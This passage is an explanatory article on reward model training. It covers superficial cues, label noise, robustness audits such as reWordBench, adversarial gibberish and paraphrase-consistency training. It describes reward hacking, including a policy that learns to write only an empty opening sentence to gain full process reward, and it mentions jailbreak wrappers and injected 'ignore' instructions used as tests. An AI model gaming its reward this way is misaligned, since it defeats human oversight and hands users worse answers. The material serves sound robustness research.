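# Adversarial and noisy inputs in reward model training

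## How reward models are trained and why they learn superficial cues

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on comparisons between answers, then use its scores to train or steer the language model that writes the answers, called the policy. Reward models tend to learn superficial cues, such as length, bullet points or a stock opening phrase, that correlate with preferred answers in the data but don't make them better. A policy trained on the scores then produces more of these cues. One family of remedies adds altered, mismatched, empty and deliberately deceptive answers to the reward model's training set, so that the cues no longer predict which answer is preferred. It is harder to establish whether the resulting model also handles inputs unlike those it trained on.

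Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Language models are now also trained with instruction tuning and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure. A reward model therefore has to respond to style to some degree, and the difficulty is keeping it from rewarding style in place of substance.

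### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The marks come from people or from another AI model. To turn them into scores, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. Then

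P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the average over all pairs of

−ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when they tie, and 2.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. Because the loss depends only on this gap, adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes nothing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons therefore fix the scores only up to a shift for each prompt. A single score, such as 7, means little by itself. The loss also doesn't include the reasons an answer was chosen. Anything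 that helps predict which answer was marked "chosen" lowers the loss, so counting words can work as well as checking facts.

### Scorers, comparers and judges

A reward model is usually a language model with a small added linear layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token and outputs one number as the score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey of reward designs, criticizes this single number as opaque. A developer who sees a score of 4.2 cannot tell whether it reflects the response's argument or its bullet points.

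A pairwise preference model reads both answers at once. In *RRM*, a Google DeepMind study, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) put the prompt and both answers into one input, label the answers A and B, and treat the probability that the model's next token is "A" as the probability that A is better. They shuffle the order of the answers during training because the model could otherwise learn to use position as a cue.

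An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict in words, often after some written reasoning. Some judges are off-the-shelf models with a suitable prompt, and others have been trained further for judging. *RightDiff* (2026) describes off-the-shelf judges as prone to stylistic shortcuts. They can also be swayed by the order in which a pair is presented. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) showed three open-weight judges the same pairs in both orders, and the judges reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items. Terminology varies between papers. *GRAM* (2025), for example, calls a pairwise comparer a "generative" reward model, a category other authors use for judges.

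### Why using the scores means searching for errors

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score can be treated as true quality plus an error, so picking the maximum selects for both quality and positive errors. If one answer in a thousand gets a large undeserved bonus, the flaw is almost invisible on a test set of ordinary pairs. But a best-of-1,000 draw has a 63% chance of including at least one such answer, which wins if the bonus is large enough.

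Reinforcement learning does the same thing by degrees. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. The policy that maximizes the expected score minus this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). An undeserved bonus of b therefore multiplies an answer's odds by e^(b/β), which is very large when β is small relative to b.

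The third use needs no reinforcement learning loop. Developers sample answers from the policy, use the reward model to label pairs of them as chosen and rejected, and train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The reward model's errors become errors in the labels, so if it favours padding, it will label more padded answers as chosen.

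Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without giving better answers. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition and proved that, if every possible policy is available, two reward functions can be safe from hacking only when one of them is constant, and therefore useless. The practical question is then how much optimisation a reward model can take before its flaws dominate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already named vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one source of reward hacking. It said that possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach was that nobody knew whether better reward models would solve the problem in practice.

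### A worked example with length

Suppose, as Liu and colleagues do, that the winning answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model can then reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. To see what the loss does with this, strip the model down to one feature: the longer answer gets a score of w and the shorter one gets 0. The average loss is

−0.8 ln σ(w) − 0.2 ln σ(−w),

and it is lowest where σ(w) = 0.8, that is, at w = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The table gives the weight for other splits, and the factor by which a policy at the optimum above would multiply the odds of a longer answer over an equally good shorter one, with β at 0.1.

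| Share of pairs won by the longer answer | Fitted weight on "longer" | Change in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none |
| 60% | 0.41 | about 58 times |
| 80% | 1.39 | about 1 million times |

A real reward model has other features, so its weight on length reflects whatever they leave unexplained. The 60–40 split in the middle row is a mild tendency, and the fitted model matches it by giving the longer answer a 60% chance of being preferred. But ranking answers by score uses only the sign of the gap between their scores, so when two answers differ only in length, the longer one always comes first.

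*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference collection, which many open reward models train on. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. On test pairs built to differ mainly in formatting, reward models preferred the formatted version 89.5% of the time. People liked the lists too, so the models' preferences differed from human judgments in only about 15% of cases. The training data favored jargon much less strongly, 54.4% to 45.6%, yet reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the jargon test pairs.

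Length is only a weak cue in some preference datasets. In the one that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, so a reward model has little length difference to learn from. A longer answer may also be better because it says more, so *One Bias After Another* (2026) counts length as a fault only where verbosity leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. It also cites earlier work in which attempts to remove the length effect overcorrected. The right weight on length is the effect that remains after accounting for content, but Liu and colleagues prove that it cannot always be determined from ordinary preference pairs.

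### Noisy inputs and wrong labels

Noise in a preference pair can affect the text or the label. Input noise is a change to the text that leaves the label correct, such as a typo in a chosen answer that is still the better one. Researchers often add such changes on purpose and call them perturbations. Label noise is an incorrect label on unchanged text.

It is hard to measure how much label noise real datasets contain. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspect labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback, 38.97% of HH-RLHF and 47.77% of SHP. The last two figures are hard to read as plain error rates, since labels that were wrong at random 48% of the time would be close to coin tosses. A flag may instead mark a pair on which reasonable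 people disagree. Jha's comparison of annotators suggests that such pairs are common. On items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two screened experts, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts on an item gave different labels about half the time.

People may not even hold on to the preferences they report. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 participants to choose between AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. They did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

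The damage from labeling errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. If errors are random, each label flips with the same probability ε. When people prefer A to B with probability p, A then wins in the data with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. For p = 0.9, the gap between the two scores is ln 9, or 2.20, without flips. With 20% of labels flipped, A wins 74% of the time and the fitted gap falls to 1.05. With 40% flipped, it falls to 0.32. The gap stays positive as long as ε is below one half, so with enough data the model still ranks A first.

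Wu's experiments roughly support this. He trained reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average score gap of an 86-million-parameter model, while a 2-billion-parameter model required 32.6%. In the worked case above, the gap halves at just under 19%. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the damage.

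One of Wu's findings does not fit the simple theory. Labels swapped half the time carry no information about length, so the fitted weight should be zero. Yet the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with 50% swaps, though the size of the rise is uncertain because the paper uses different symbols for the two coefficients. A network trained on pure noise apparently produces scores that track length rather than random scores. Wu also used this model for best-of-n selection and checked the results against a gold reward, a more trusted score that here came from the model trained on clean labels. By that measure, selection did no better than random choice, even though the noise-trained model's own scores rose as n grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found hacking under best-of-n even without label noise, and more of it with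 25% random flips or with less training data.

Unlike random errors, labeling errors that follow a pattern can teach the reward model a superficial cue. Suppose length has no bearing on quality, so the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, but in one pair out of five the annotator skims and picks the longer answer. Half of those picks are right by luck, so only 10% of all labels are wrong. The longer answer now wins 60% of pairs, and the fitted weight on length is 0.41. If 10% of labels were instead flipped at random, the weight would stay at zero. Collecting more data from the same annotators would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise without moving it toward zero.

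There is evidence that real labeling errors are systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two feedback datasets leaned in particular directions. Filtering out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that one person's labels also shift with their state during the work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a related effect from early experiments, in which reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn only the format of the text.

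### What label smoothing can and cannot repair

Two changes to the loss deal with random flips. Let L be the Bradley–Terry loss on a pair as labelled and L′ the loss with the label swapped. Label smoothing trains on

(1 − ε)L + εL′.

With label smoothing at rate ε, the loss for a single pair is lowest when the reward gap is ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 when ε is 0.1, whereas the plain loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. Smoothing thus keeps a network from becoming extremely confident about one wrong label, but it does not correct for flipped labels. If labels are also flipped at rate ε, the smoothed loss acts on average like the plain loss with a flip rate of 2ε(1 − ε), so 20% noise has the effect of 32% and the gaps shrink further.

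Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the swapped loss instead:

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaging this over labels that flip with probability ε cancels the two swapped terms and leaves exactly the loss on clean labels. They devised the corrected loss for DPO and showed that it also applies to reward models. In one test, on writing positive film reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels, trained reward models on them, and then trained policies with those reward models. A sentiment classifier served as the gold reward. The average gold reward was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss, against 0.99 with clean labels. The correction needs more data. In their analysis of DPO, the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 25 at a flip rate of 40%.

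Both methods assume one flip rate for all pairs, but Pan and colleagues object that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more errors than easy ones. When errors are systematic, the correction can backfire. The skimming annotators described earlier, for example, mislabel 10% of pairs. Setting ε to the true rate of 0.1 raises the weight on length from 0.41 to 0.51, although the correct weight is zero. The formula treats the annotators' bias toward length as a true preference weakened by random noise, so it strengthens that bias. To remove such a cue, the reward model needs pairs in which the correct label contradicts the cue.

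### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Added pairs cover only the flaws that someone has anticipated or found, so it matters how the hardened reward model handles out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike its training data. These inputs can differ in three ways. They may contain a new kind of perturbation, as when a model trained on typos is given paraphrases. They may come from a new subject area, as when a model trained on everyday chat scores medical advice. Or they may be the output of a policy optimised against the reward model.

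Robustness to one of these kinds of input is little evidence of robustness to the others. Training on typos can make a reward model's scores less sensitive to spelling without reducing its preference for long answers, in both chat and medicine. Robustness to an optimised policy is likewise little evidence of robustness to typos, because policies seldom write them. A test set of paraphrases or medical questions stays fixed, but a policy's answers change in response to the scores, so repairing one flaw pushes the policy toward another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. In their demonstration, a length penalty shortened a policy's answers as intended, but the policy became overconfident.

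### Where the idea came from, and the inputs in use

The proposal to train reward functions against deliberate attempts to fool them goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). It suggested making the reward function itself an agent that could look for situations the learning system rates highly but a human rates low. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that the 2016 paper did not implement this idea.

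Researchers have since added these kinds of input to reward-model training:

- paraphrases, typos, swapped tokens and small random shifts in the network's internal representation of the text, with the original label kept
- answers to a different question, which lose to an on-topic answer and get a tie label, meaning equal scores, when paired with each other
- rewrites that change one property, such as length or jargon, and leave the rest of the answer as it was
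- empty answers, such as a stock opening phrase with nothing after it, labelled as wrong
- adversarial examples: bad answers that score well, which an attacking model or a guided search has found, labelled as rejected

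## What altered and meaningless inputs reveal about existing reward models

Training on perturbed inputs is worthwhile only if ordinary reward models handle such inputs badly. To test this, researchers take preference pairs from an existing benchmark, change the text in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, and run the same model on both versions. Models that lead public leaderboards often do much worse on the altered pairs than on the originals.

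### Score consistency and ranking consistency

Let x′, A′ and B′ be altered versions of a prompt and its two answers. A reward model has score consistency if an altered answer gets about the same score as the original:

r(x′, A′) ≈ r(x, A).

Ranking consistency requires only that the order of the two answers survives:

r(x′, A′) > r(x′, B′) exactly when r(x, A) > r(x, B).

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on ranking rather than score consistency, because an altered answer may deserve a different score. For example, putting an answer in quotation marks doesn't change its meaning but arguably makes the style worse, so a reward model may be right to take off a point. A test of score consistency would count that as a failure. If both answers are put in quotation marks, the style of both worsens equally, and the better one should still rank higher. Ranking is also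 unaffected by the arbitrary shift in Bradley–Terry scores, which can differ between the original prompt and the altered one.

The ranking test can miss some flaws, however. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to any answer that ends with a web link. Adding a link to both answers doesn't change their ranking, because both gain the same bonus. But a policy could still gain 3 points on every answer by ending it with a link. Wu and colleagues also checked raw scores, and found transformations that barely affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically. They suggest treating their accuracy results as a lower bound on the damage.

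A drop in accuracy can hide how many verdicts changed, because newly corrected mistakes offset new ones. If accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, anywhere from 2% to 22% of the verdicts may have changed. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) count only the pairs that a model judged correctly before the change. This separates bias from errors the model was already making.

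Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how consistently they rank answers across paraphrases. In *RMGAP* (2026), the scorer Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B reaches 70.0% accuracy on pairs and 58.0% ranking consistency. The much larger Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank a whole list of answers at once, reaches 69.8% accuracy but only 16.3% consistency. High consistency alone doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly consistent.

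### The reWordBench audit

reWordBench starts from RewardBench, a standard test set on which the best reward models exceed 95% accuracy, and applies 28 transformations to its pairs. They fall into three groups:

- Nine controlled transformations use fixed templates. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of both answers.
- Ten naturalistic transformations imitate the noise of real use. One replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, so that "ocean" becomes "pcean".
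- Nine targeted transformations apply to code, mathematics or safety. One shortens Python programs by renaming variables and removing unneeded spaces.

Wu and colleagues tested ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard as of 2 December 2024. Seven were scorers with 3 billion to 27 billion parameters, and three were pairwise comparers with 8 billion or 70 billion. They applied the same transformations to every model and expected attacks tuned to a particular model to do more harm. The table shows accuracy before and after seven of the transformations for two of the scorers and one comparer.

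| Transformation | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (comparer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
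| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Comment "# bad" on each line of the better program, "# good" on the worse | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| The other answer's code appended to each program | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |

Quotation marks have almost no effect, and typos do modest harm. These three models lose between 8 and 16 points when the text is paraphrased, although a paraphrase looks far more like normal text than a string of typos does. Larger models and comparers are also affected.

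The mathematics result exposes a flaw in the benchmark as well as in the models. In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final result in a LaTeX box and the wrong solution puts it under an "# Answer" heading. A reward model could therefore get every pair right from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from above 95% to 73%, so at least a fifth of its choices depended on the format. Changes in accuracy for the other nine models ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 19.

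Higher accuracy can also be a bad sign. QRM-Llama3.1-8B, another of the scorers, went from 70% to 91% accuracy on Python pairs when every line of both programs carried the comment "# bad". The comment is unrelated to which program works, yet adding it changed at least a fifth of the model's judgments.

The audit also casts doubt on leaderboard rankings. For 18 of the 28 transformations, the scorer with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead on the altered ones. But the original margins were thin. On the original pairs used for the quotation-mark test, three scorers had 92% accuracy and a fourth had 91%, so a small disturbance could reorder them. The finding is better evidence that close rankings are unreliable than that the leading model was poor.

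### Which changes keep the meaning

These figures show a fault in the reward model only if the better answer is still better after the alteration. This is clearest for look-alike letters, since a Cyrillic "е" and a Latin "e" look the same to a human reader. Accuracy still falls by more than 30 points for all three models in the table. However, a policy has little reason to write Cyrillic letters in English words, so this weakness matters more for scanned text or text from someone trying to fool the model.

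The results for the naturalistic changes are less certain. Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B write the paraphrases, and they say that none of the naturalistic changes is certain to keep the meaning exactly. For some changes, they required a similarity score of at least 0.7 from a separate text-comparison model. That still let through an answer that changed from "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin in Shark" when it was converted to speech and back to text. A paraphrase can also improve a clumsy rejected answer or obscure the detail that made the chosen one better. Some of the 8 to 16 points may therefore reflect pairs that became harder to judge.

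Other transformations keep the meaning in principle but test a different skill, such as decoding a cipher. One shifts each letter of the prompt by 13 places, and GRM-Llama3-8B fell from 92% to 28% on it. A model that can't decode the prompt can't use it to judge the answers. Another test shifts letters by two places, but the paper's example prompt describes the shift as 13.

Of the two code tests at the bottom of the table, the one that appends code is stronger evidence of a flaw in the model. The other test adds comments, which don't affect what a program does, but a person might reasonably prefer an answer that doesn't label each of its own lines "bad". The Python programs all end in a return statement, so code appended after it never runs. Both answers then contain the same code in opposite order, and only the part that comes first matters. An accuracy of 15% means that the model usually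 preferred the answer whose working code never ran.

The safety transformations wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, a prompt written to keep a model from refusing. The wrapper changes what the user asks for, so the ranking should hold only because a refusal is still the right answer. Some models no longer ranked the refusal higher. On one jailbreak, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Self-taught Evaluator, which compares responses, fell from 91% to 8%, while that of Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B rose from 91% to 96%.

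Few studies ask people to check whether the changes are harmless. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had three graduate researchers examine 500 altered mathematical solutions. The changes had damaged 1.1% of the solutions with added confidence markers such as "clearly", 3.6% of those with added restatements, and 11.3% of those with reordered steps, even though the software was meant to preserve the dependencies between steps. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of 68 text perturbations for testing language models in general, measures how well each one preserves meaning, which revealed two defects in its own transformations. It also notes that studies tend to write their own versions of the same perturbation, which makes their robustness figures hard to compare.

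### Pairs in which style and quality disagree

Changing both answers in the same way tests whether a reward model is unaffected by changes that shouldn't matter, but not whether it detects a real fault in a polished answer. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench to test the latter, using 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a faulty one. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure. The faulty versions average 1.01 times as many words as the good ones, so length doesn't reveal which answer is faulty.

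Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Accuracy also varied widely by type of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly in every pair with one type of broken legal reasoning, but in only 21.4% of pairs where the faulty answer lacked necessary caveats. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model averaged 79.9%, while a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 82.8%.

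*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) builds a test set from real votes rather than planted faults. It draws on Arena Human Preference 140K, a public collection of people's choices between AI answers, and selects pairs in which style points to one answer and the human vote to the other. Five scorers agreed with the voters on 20.3% to 50.7% of these pairs, with a mean of 32.8%. Most of them usually followed style when it conflicted with the vote, but these results don't give their error rate on ordinary pairs, because the set leaves out those in which style and vote agree. The same five averaged 67.0% on the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, which introduces one of 12 irrelevant attributes, such as an invented citation or a very confident tone.

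### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The answers in these benchmarks are readable, but Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for high-scoring text that didn't have to mean anything. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They found high-scoring strings of repeated fragments and words from several languages that readers would dismiss as nonsense.

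An experiment compared GPT-5's answer to each of 100 prompts with eight nonsense strings found by search. In its two versions, 97.6% and 100% of the strings scored higher than GPT-5's answer, with average scores of 33.6 and 43.8 against 17.5. Random strings averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answer, so the reward model does give most nonsense low scores, and high-scoring nonsense is rare enough that finding it takes a search.

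The KL penalty makes it unlikely that a policy would learn to produce these gibberish strings in ordinary training. The higher-scoring strings beat GPT-5's answers by 26.3 points, which at β = 0.1 multiplies their odds by e^263. But if both answers are 2,000 tokens long, that advantage is canceled when the starting model gives each gibberish token a probability 12% lower, on average, than it gives the tokens of the normal answer. Scrambled multilingual text is probably much less likely than that. Training without the penalty removes this protection. Ranking first on RewardBench 2 doesn't protect a reward model either, because the benchmark's test pairs contain nothing like these strings. Fluent bad answers are a more practical danger, because the starting model already gives them a relatively high probability, and attackers trained to write them have also succeeded.

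### Process reward models and fluent mistakes

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution instead of the answer as a whole. Developers use them mostly in mathematics, to guide a search or to supply rewards during training. In principle they should be harder to fool, because each step is checked separately.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, which score solutions between 0 and 1. Four changes of style, such as rephrasing or added wordiness, lowered the average score by no more than 0.04. Four other changes, which broke the link between question and solution or damaged the reasoning, should have lowered the score sharply. The table shows the average change in score.

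| Damage | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers in the question, old solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted into a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. This conclusion fits Skywork better than Qwen, which reacts strongly to wrong numbers and, in most cases, to unfounded assumptions. Even Qwen gives high scores to many solutions that answer an unrelated question. The paper is inconsistent on this test, because its text describes Skywork as the model that reliably penalises the mismatch, but its averages show a smaller score drop for Skywork than for Qwen.

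The finding that style hardly matters also has limits. Shihab and colleagues added whole steps that merely restated earlier ones, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B raised its score by more than 10% on 47.6% of solutions. How a model combines its step scores may explain part of the difference. Tiwari and colleagues took the lowest step score as Qwen's verdict, and padding does little to raise a minimum. An average is easier to inflate. If k steps have a mean score of s, and m added steps have a mean of t, the overall mean changes by

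m(t − s) / (k + m).

Adding three restatements scored at 0.9 to five steps averaging 0.6 raises the mean to 0.71. Reordering steps did more harm to other models. Math-Shepherd-7B, for example, raised its score by over 10% on 32.8% of solutions. The 10% is relative to the original score, so a tiny increase counts when a solution started near zero.

Tiwari and colleagues then used process reward models to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as the reward, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because that sentence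 contains no mistake, a reward model that checks for the first wrong step does not penalize it. AI judges can also wrongly reward similarly empty openings.

A policy this small would struggle with AIME problems under any reward, so its low accuracy is less informative than the fact that its score rose anyway. To find the source of the rise, the researchers rephrased the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy had scored 0.246 before training, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02. The two tests used different sizes of model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a reward model can appear insensitive to style until training pushes a policy toward the style it rewards.

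## Training on paraphrases, typos, token swaps and embedding noise

A developer can make a reward model less sensitive to wording by altering answers during training and penalising the model when its scores change. Two studies of this method seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues trained reward models on paraphrases, and the benefit carried over to changes that the models hadn't trained on. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared paraphrases with typos, token swaps, inserted sentences and noise inside the network, and found that paraphrases gave the least protection against attack.

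### Paraphrases as extra data or as a penalty

Wu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset that gives each answer numerical ratings instead of marking one of two answers as chosen. Their reward model therefore predicts ratings. If s is the rating of answer A, the loss for that answer is the squared error

(r(x, A) − s)².

HelpSteer2 has five ratings per answer, and the researchers combine the five predictions into one score, but the single-rating version shows how the method works.

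Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrased every answer A into a second version, A′. The prompts stayed as they were, because paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early experiments. One way to use A′ is data augmentation, which treats it as another answer with the same rating:

(r(x, A) − s)² + (r(x, A′) − s)².

The other is to penalise the difference between the two scores:

(r(x, A) − s)² + α(r(x, A) − r(x, A′))².

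Wu and colleagues set α, the strength of the penalty, to 10. Suppose the rating is 0.7 and the reward model gives the original 0.8 and the paraphrase 0.4. With data augmentation, the loss is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. With the penalty, it is 0.1² + 10 × 0.4² = 1.61, and 1.6 of that comes from the difference between the two scores.

Data augmentation also discourages disagreement, but weakly. If a and b are the errors on the original and the paraphrase, then

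a² + b² = ½(a + b)² + ½(a − b)².

The last term penalizes the difference between the scores with a weight of one half, while Wu and colleagues use a weight of ten. With preference pairs instead of ratings, labeling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie would have a similar effect, since the Bradley–Terry loss on a tie is about 0.69 + d²/8 for a small score gap d.

The penalty is zero whenever the reward model gives both versions the same score, even if that score is wrong. If both get 0.4, only the rating term pushes the scores towards 0.7. As α grows, the penalty pushes the reward model more strongly to ignore small differences in text, including some that matter.

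### Gains on altered text and losses on ordinary text

Wu and colleagues trained three reward models from the same instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. They trained the first on ratings only, the second with paraphrases as extra data, and the third with the penalty. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and on the altered pairs of reWordBench. "Hard chat" covers conversations whose answers differ subtly.

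| Category | Ratings only | Paraphrases as data | Penalty (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues measure robustness by the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs, and the penalty gives the smallest drop in every category. But the drop also shrinks when accuracy on the original pairs falls. On hard chat, the penalty reduces the drop from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that reduction comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, while accuracy on altered pairs rose by 3.6 points.

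On safety, the model with the penalty scores 5.7 points lower on the original pairs and 2.2 points lower on the altered ones. Its drop from original to altered pairs is smaller only because it lost more accuracy on the originals. Wu and colleagues suggest that it does worse on safety because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. But HelpSteer2 has no explicit code or arithmetic examples either, and accuracy on altered reasoning pairs rose by 3.2 points.

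They also argue that accuracy on altered pairs is a better measure of quality, because a high score on the original benchmark may reflect overfitting. This concern is reasonable for models at the top of the leaderboard, whose developers compete on that benchmark. It applies less to these three models, which were all trained on the same general-purpose dataset. Their drops of 1.7 to 5.7 points on ordinary pairs probably reflect a real decline in quality.

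The model trained on paraphrases, but the penalty also reduced the drop on other transformations, which is evidence of transfer. In chat, the drop fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points on other transformations and from 5.0 to 1.4 on paraphrases. In hard chat, it fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points on other transformations but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on paraphrases. The small change on paraphrases is odd, because the same Llama model wrote them for both training and testing.

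One possible reason is that some paraphrases blur the difference between the answers, which no training could restore. Another is that the penalty makes scores less sensitive to text in general without teaching the model much about paraphrases, which would also explain the lower accuracy on ordinary pairs. The paper also reports a paraphrase result for reasoning, but this is hard to interpret because the paper lists paraphrasing as not applicable to mathematics or code.

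The largest reported gain is on a transformation that quotes the better answer before the prompt and adds an instruction to ignore the quotation. This transformation leaves both answers unchanged and looks nothing like a paraphrase. The table shows accuracy at different penalty strengths.

| α | Original pairs | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 80.8% | 59.5% |
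| 5 | 83.3% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 65.8% |
| 20 | 80.2% | 72.0% |

Without the penalty, accuracy was far below chance, so quoting the better answer in the prompt usually made the reward model prefer the worse one. At α = 20, accuracy was 43.8 points higher on altered pairs and 5.3 points lower on the original pairs. A lower starting point can't explain the gain, which is also much larger than the average across transformations. Wu and colleagues note that the best α varies by transformation. The figures at α = 3 and α = 5 are slightly out of order, which suggests that differences of two or three points between these models mean little.

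### Edits that must not raise the score

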